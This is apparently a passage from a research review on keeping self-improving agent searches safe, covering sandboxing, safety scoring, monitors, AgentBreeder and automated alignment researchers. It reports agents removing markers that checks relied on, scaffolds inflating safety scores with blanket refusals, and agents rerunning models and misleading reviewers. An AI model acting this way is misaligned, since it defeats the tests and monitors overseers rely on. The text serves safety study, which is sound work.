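| 299 | 1.0% | $72,000 | $1,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | $716,000 | $10,000 |

Running short tests, such as single harmful requests, on every agent would therefore be affordable. Long tests, in which an agent works on a realistic project and has many chances to do damage, could cost more than the search itself. These prices are from 2025 and have probably changed. Agents that scored better also tended to cost more to run, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones.

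Staging can also reduce the amount of safety testing, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's rule would work badly for this because it tests high scorers most thoroughly, and a low-scoring agent with a dangerous edit may become the ancestor of the final winner. A short first stage also misses many unsafe agents, since an agent that fails 5% of safety tasks has a 60% chance of passing ten in a row.

Sheth and colleagues suggest a hierarchy in which monitors that use little compute screen everything and pass suspicious cases to more capable monitors that use more. In a search over agents, the first monitor could look for edits that affect passwords, network access or deletion. A more compute-intensive test could wait until the outer loop selects an agent as a parent, since an agent without descendants cannot pass anything on through its lineage. Running the same test on an agent that hasn't changed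 itself, as in SEABench, would help show whether the edits caused a failure.

Another option is to test only the agent that the search produces. At the SWE-bench price, even 2,995 tasks would cost about $17,000 for one agent. The result applies only to that version, so the agent must stop editing itself after the test or be tested again. Other safeguards would have to cover what the agents do during the search.

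### What sandboxing covers

The main safeguard during a search is the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the sandbox kept agents from modifying the host system, so an agent that deleted every file it could find would have destroyed only its own workspace. The agents' command tool had no internet access, but they could install common software packages from a copy of the public package collections.

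Such isolation protects the surrounding computers as long as the sandbox itself has no flaws. It is especially useful in an open-ended search because it works whether or not anyone predicted the agent's behaviour. But the sandbox needs some openings. The agents had to exchange text with models on the providers' computers, and the packages brought in code that other people had written.

A time limit stops an agent that gets stuck or uses too many resources, but it doesn't prevent harm that takes only a few seconds. It also applies to each execution separately. Edits stay in the archive after an execution ends, so a change can develop over a two-week run even if every execution is short.

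The sandbox also can't make the agents evolved in it safe to use elsewhere. The log with the settings would have been harmless in the sandbox, which contained no real passwords, but the agent would have leaked real ones once someone used it in an office. Zhang and colleagues did not use their evolved agents in real development work, and they advise against running them without a sandbox.

Ecoffet and colleagues describe the same problem in robotics, where a robot trained in simulation can fail in the real world. They suggest using two simulators, a simple one for the search and a more accurate one for the final test. For a coding agent, the second environment could contain fake passwords, private files and an email account that records every message. Testers could then see whether the agent leaks secrets, but only the kinds they thought to include.

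## Putting safety into what the loop selects for

Tests and monitors can reveal that an evolved agent is unsafe, but the search will go on producing such agents unless the results affect which candidates it keeps. Instead of relying on the language model's own alignment, a developer can change the selection rule in one of three ways:

- A safety score counts alongside capability, so a candidate can make up for weak safety with strong performance.
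- A minimum criterion sets a level of safety that every candidate must reach. Safety beyond that level earns nothing extra.
- Constrained exploration marks off a region that the search may not enter. The outer loop rejects candidates in that region without running them.

Suppose a search has produced four coding agents and can keep two. The safety tests measure whether an agent refuses harmful requests, but not whether it copies files to an outside server, which agent D does.

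| Agent | Coding tasks solved | Safety tests passed | Copies files to an outside server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | No |
| B | 60% | 95% | No |
| C | 50% | 92% | No |
| D | 75% | 96% | Yes |

If the outer loop adds the two percentages, it keeps D (171) and A (160). If it requires 90% on the safety tests and then takes the best coders, it keeps D and B. If it rejects any code that contacts an outside server and then takes the best coders, it keeps A and B. If it applies both the 90% minimum and the server ban, only B and C remain, the two weakest coders.

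Safety scoring also happens later, because the outer loop has to run D to score it, and by then D may have copied the files. Constrained exploration avoids this, provided that the outer loop can detect the problem from the code alone.

### What each rule costs

Adding a safety score to a coding score requires deciding how much weight each gets. The sum in the example weights them equally. If safety counted double, the outer loop would keep D and B instead of D and A.

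A minimum is easier to explain, and many systems already have one for other purposes. The Darwin Gödel Machine admits only agents that run and can still edit code. Ren and colleagues report that in practice, systems that rewrite their whole scaffold put each update through a verifier, which can include safety checks. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) proposes adding safety evaluations to the benchmarks, so that each agent must pass them before it edits the next version. But a minimum can discard stepping stones. Agent A is the best coder in the example, and one of its descendants might have been both capable and safe.

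Sheth and colleagues suggest constraining exploration by keeping the search within a set distance of behaviour already known to be safe. A language model could estimate novelty and risk where no formula exists. They also suggest limiting how much more complex or novel each result may be than the last, so that human reviewers can keep up. Both ideas conflict with novelty search, which rewards distance from earlier results. A search could still travel far in small steps if the developer added each tested behaviour to the safe set, but it would have to wait for the tests.

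### AgentBreeder

*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) searches for agent scaffolds that are both capable and safe. The search starts with seven hand-made scaffolds. In each of 20 generations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes ten new ones by altering one scaffold or combining two. The scaffolds run on GPT-4o mini.

The program groups scaffolds with similar names and code into clusters, which act as the cells do in MAP-Elites. Within each cluster, it picks parents from the Pareto front, the scaffolds that no other scaffold matches or beats on both measures. If the four agents above formed one cluster, the front would be A and D, because D beats B and C on both coding and safety.

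Rosser and Foerster ran the search separately on three capability benchmarks: DROP (reading comprehension), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They tested safety with harmful questions from the SaladData collection, reworded to get past a model's safeguards. A language model judged the answers against written principles. They also measured helpfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, but the search did not use those scores for selection.

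They report that safety rose by 79.4% on average while capability held steady or improved. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites this figure as evidence that scaffold design has a major effect on safety. The increase varied widely between runs. The 79.4% is a relative increase over the safest hand-made scaffold, which scored 40.8%. The table compares that scaffold with the best overall evolved scaffold from each run, using 250 new questions per benchmark.

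| Run | Scaffold | Capability | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Safest hand-made | 71.4 | 40.8 | 85.2 |
| DROP | Evolved | 62.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| MMLU | Safest hand-made | 79.2 | 40.8 | 85.2 |
| MMLU | Evolved | 84.0 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| GPQA | Safest hand-made | 30.8 | 40.8 | 85.2 |
| GPQA | Evolved | 36.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 |

The safety score roughly doubled in two runs but rose by only 8.4 points in the third, where the confidence intervals overlap. The claim about capability doesn't hold for DROP, where the evolved scaffold scored 62.0 and the best hand-made one scored 78.0. The largest reported gain in capability, 21% on GPQA, came from a different scaffold, which scored 52.0 for safety and only 57.6 for helpfulness.

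The highest safety score in the GPQA run, 95.2, came from a scaffold that scored only 49.6 on helpfulness. Rosser and Foerster found that scaffolds could inflate their safety scores by answering "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" to any question outside their field, and excluded such scaffolds when choosing the best one. The standard changes that Claude could be told to make included adding a fail-safe that returns a default answer when it detects harm, which may have made blanket refusal easy to find.

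### Leaving safety out, or reversing it

In a second version, the search selected only for capability. The most capable evolved scaffold scored higher on safety than the most capable hand-made one in the DROP run (39.4 versus 31.2) and the MMLU run (58.0 versus 17.8), but lower in the GPQA run (43.8 versus 55.6). Rosser and Foerster describe the effect as a modest improvement. A rise of 40 points in one run and a fall of 12 in another look more like drift in a quality that the search didn't select for, although three runs are too few to be sure.

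A third version rewarded unsafe answers. Claude's instructions did not ask for unsafe scaffolds, so any increase in harm had to come from selection. After ten generations on DROP, the most harmful scaffold gave unsafe answers to 81.6% of the test questions. It scored 67.7 on DROP, close to the 68.2 of a plain step-by-step scaffold, so its capability score alone would not have shown that it was unsafe.

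From this, Rosser and Foerster conclude that unsafe scaffolds are easier to find than safe ones. The evidence is weak. The plain scaffold already gave unsafe answers to 76.8% of the questions, and the margins of error are about as large as the difference. The most capable scaffold from the same run gave unsafe answers to only 26.0%.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner made safety the main goal of the search in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten alignment failures out of small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, power seeking and sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken belief).

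For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature and the results so far, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper. The small model then trained with that method for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result. The agents shared their code and scores, so they could build on one another's methods.

The study combined all three kinds of rule. Its safety score covered three to five benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark b, the program calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

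closed(b) = (score_b − baseline_b) / (1 − baseline_b)

It then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which drops sharply when a method does very poorly on even one benchmark. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 2% of three gaps has an ordinary average of 61% but a geometric mean of 25%. If a method makes no progress on one benchmark, its score is zero.

Capability was the minimum criterion, so the program disqualified a method if the trained model did clearly worse than the original on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. With a few hundred questions per test, "clearly" meant a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winning models passed, although all of them got worse at following instructions, five by 9.5 to 12.0 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in capability but not a smaller loss.

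Before any training, a monitor checked each method's code and rejected any that used benchmark data or learned from a larger model's output, so only approved methods received a score.

### Held-out tests and the human comparison

The agents knew which benchmarks determined their score but never saw the test questions. They also knew that a hidden benchmark would test the methods for each failure, but not which one. For jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), the search used HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and the hidden test was StrongREJECT. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Some hidden tests were more similar to the search benchmarks than others, and the one for power seeking used unseen games from a benchmark the agents were already optimising for.

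Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it could no longer serve as an independent test. They tested the chosen methods with Petri instead, an audit in which one language model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

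For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the automated result is the best of about 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. In a separate test with 30 runs of each kind, starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

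The search was not very open-ended because its score stayed fixed, as in AlphaEvolve. The methods also had much in common. For sycophancy, 98% of them followed the same basic approach, and the variety of ideas declined slightly during the runs. When a language model rejected proposals that weren't novel enough, the winning methods became more novel than the human ideas. In the Petri audit, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

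The study also selected the models being repaired, while the agents repairing them kept the same weights and scaffold. It therefore supports using a search to improve safety, but provides little evidence on whether a search for capability stays safe when safety is part of its score.

### Finding wanted results without running dangerous ones

In all these experiments, the program ran each candidate before measuring how safe it was. That is acceptable for test questions but not for a robot that could break itself. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a benchmark called Selective Discovery to test whether a search can assess a candidate's safety before running it.

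One version uses MAP-Elites. The program receives a list of wanted cells and a list of unwanted cells, and the designer controls which occupied cells reproduce more often. The search succeeds if it fills every wanted cell with a high-scoring candidate and never finds a high-scoring candidate for an unwanted cell. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest using how the cells relate in meaning. For example, if the cells were types of object and swords were unwanted, the designer might reproduce knives less often. This could also slow progress towards wanted objects with blades, such as scissors.

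A simpler version uses novelty search. The program must discover as many new ways of moving as possible without ever evaluating one that crashes into a wall. This test is stricter because a single crash is a failure, while the MAP-Elites version tolerates poor candidates in unwanted cells. The program would have to predict crashes before evaluating any movement. If the search proposed 500 movements that would crash, the predictor would need a miss rate of no more than about 1 in 10,000 to have a 95% chance of catching them all.

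The proposal also covers how many discoveries would be lost in reaching a given level of confidence. A search that never tries anything new would have a perfect safety record, so the useful result is the number of discoveries lost for each reduction in risk.

### A part that the agents cannot change

A selection rule works only while it stays in force. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the Darwin Gödel Machine an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. This part might also enforce the selection rule, but they don't describe a design. It would fit naturally in the outer loop, because the agents already cannot edit the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

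*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a system that keeps all its safeguards in such protected parts. ("Harness" is another word for scaffold.) The safeguards include a fixed interface for running the agent, isolated sandboxes, a check that accepts only edits to the scaffold, limited network access for the part that proposes edits, and a scan of the agents' work for reward hacking. The paper recommends keeping the same separation when people use such agents, and reviewing the evolved code.

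The evidence the judge relies on needs protection too. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's experiment with fake test logs, an agent defeated checks it couldn't edit by removing the markers they relied on. A judge that can stop the search also needs a sensible threshold for doing so. If it wrongly flags 1% of safe agents and stops the search at the first flag, a run of 80 safe agents has a 55% chance of being stopped by mistake. It would be more practical to discard a single suspicious agent and stop the run only for severe or repeated problems.

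### When the safety score becomes the target

The main objection to selecting for safety is that a safety score gives the search one more measure to exploit. AgentBreeder's blanket refusals are a clear example. A developer who picked the safest scaffold from the GPQA run would have ended up with a much less helpful one.

One reply is to measure the obvious ways of cheating too. Chen and colleagues did this when Claude Sonnet 5 searched for data to align an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. They rejected any solution that made the model refuse more harmless requests, become more aware of being tested, or get significantly worse on any of the ten failures. After about 60 hours, the best solution scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Petri was both the search target and the final measure, so this result is weaker evidence than the main study's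 results on hidden benchmarks.

Another reply is to require a minimum safety score instead of rewarding higher scores, because a candidate that has passed then gains nothing by looking even safer. Selection can still favour candidates that pass by luck. Suppose an agent must behave safely on 90% of test tasks, and its true rate is 85%. It has a 40% chance of passing a test of 20 tasks, and if the search produces ten such agents, at least one will almost certainly pass. With 200 tasks, each agent's chance falls to about 3%.

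The automated researchers tried to exploit this kind of luck. After the runs, a monitor read their work and flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 cases, an agent had rerun the same model hoping for a better score. Ten involved training data that copied a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer. One rerun reached the top three for its failure, but none of the flagged methods became a reported result. Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one could tamper with the scoring.

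None of this helps with a failure that nobody has thought to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or were too minor in weaker models to justify one. Keeping each candidate close to behaviour that people have already tested offers some protection because it doesn't require naming the harm in advance. But small changes can still be dangerous, and the limit slows the discoveries that open-ended search is meant to produce.
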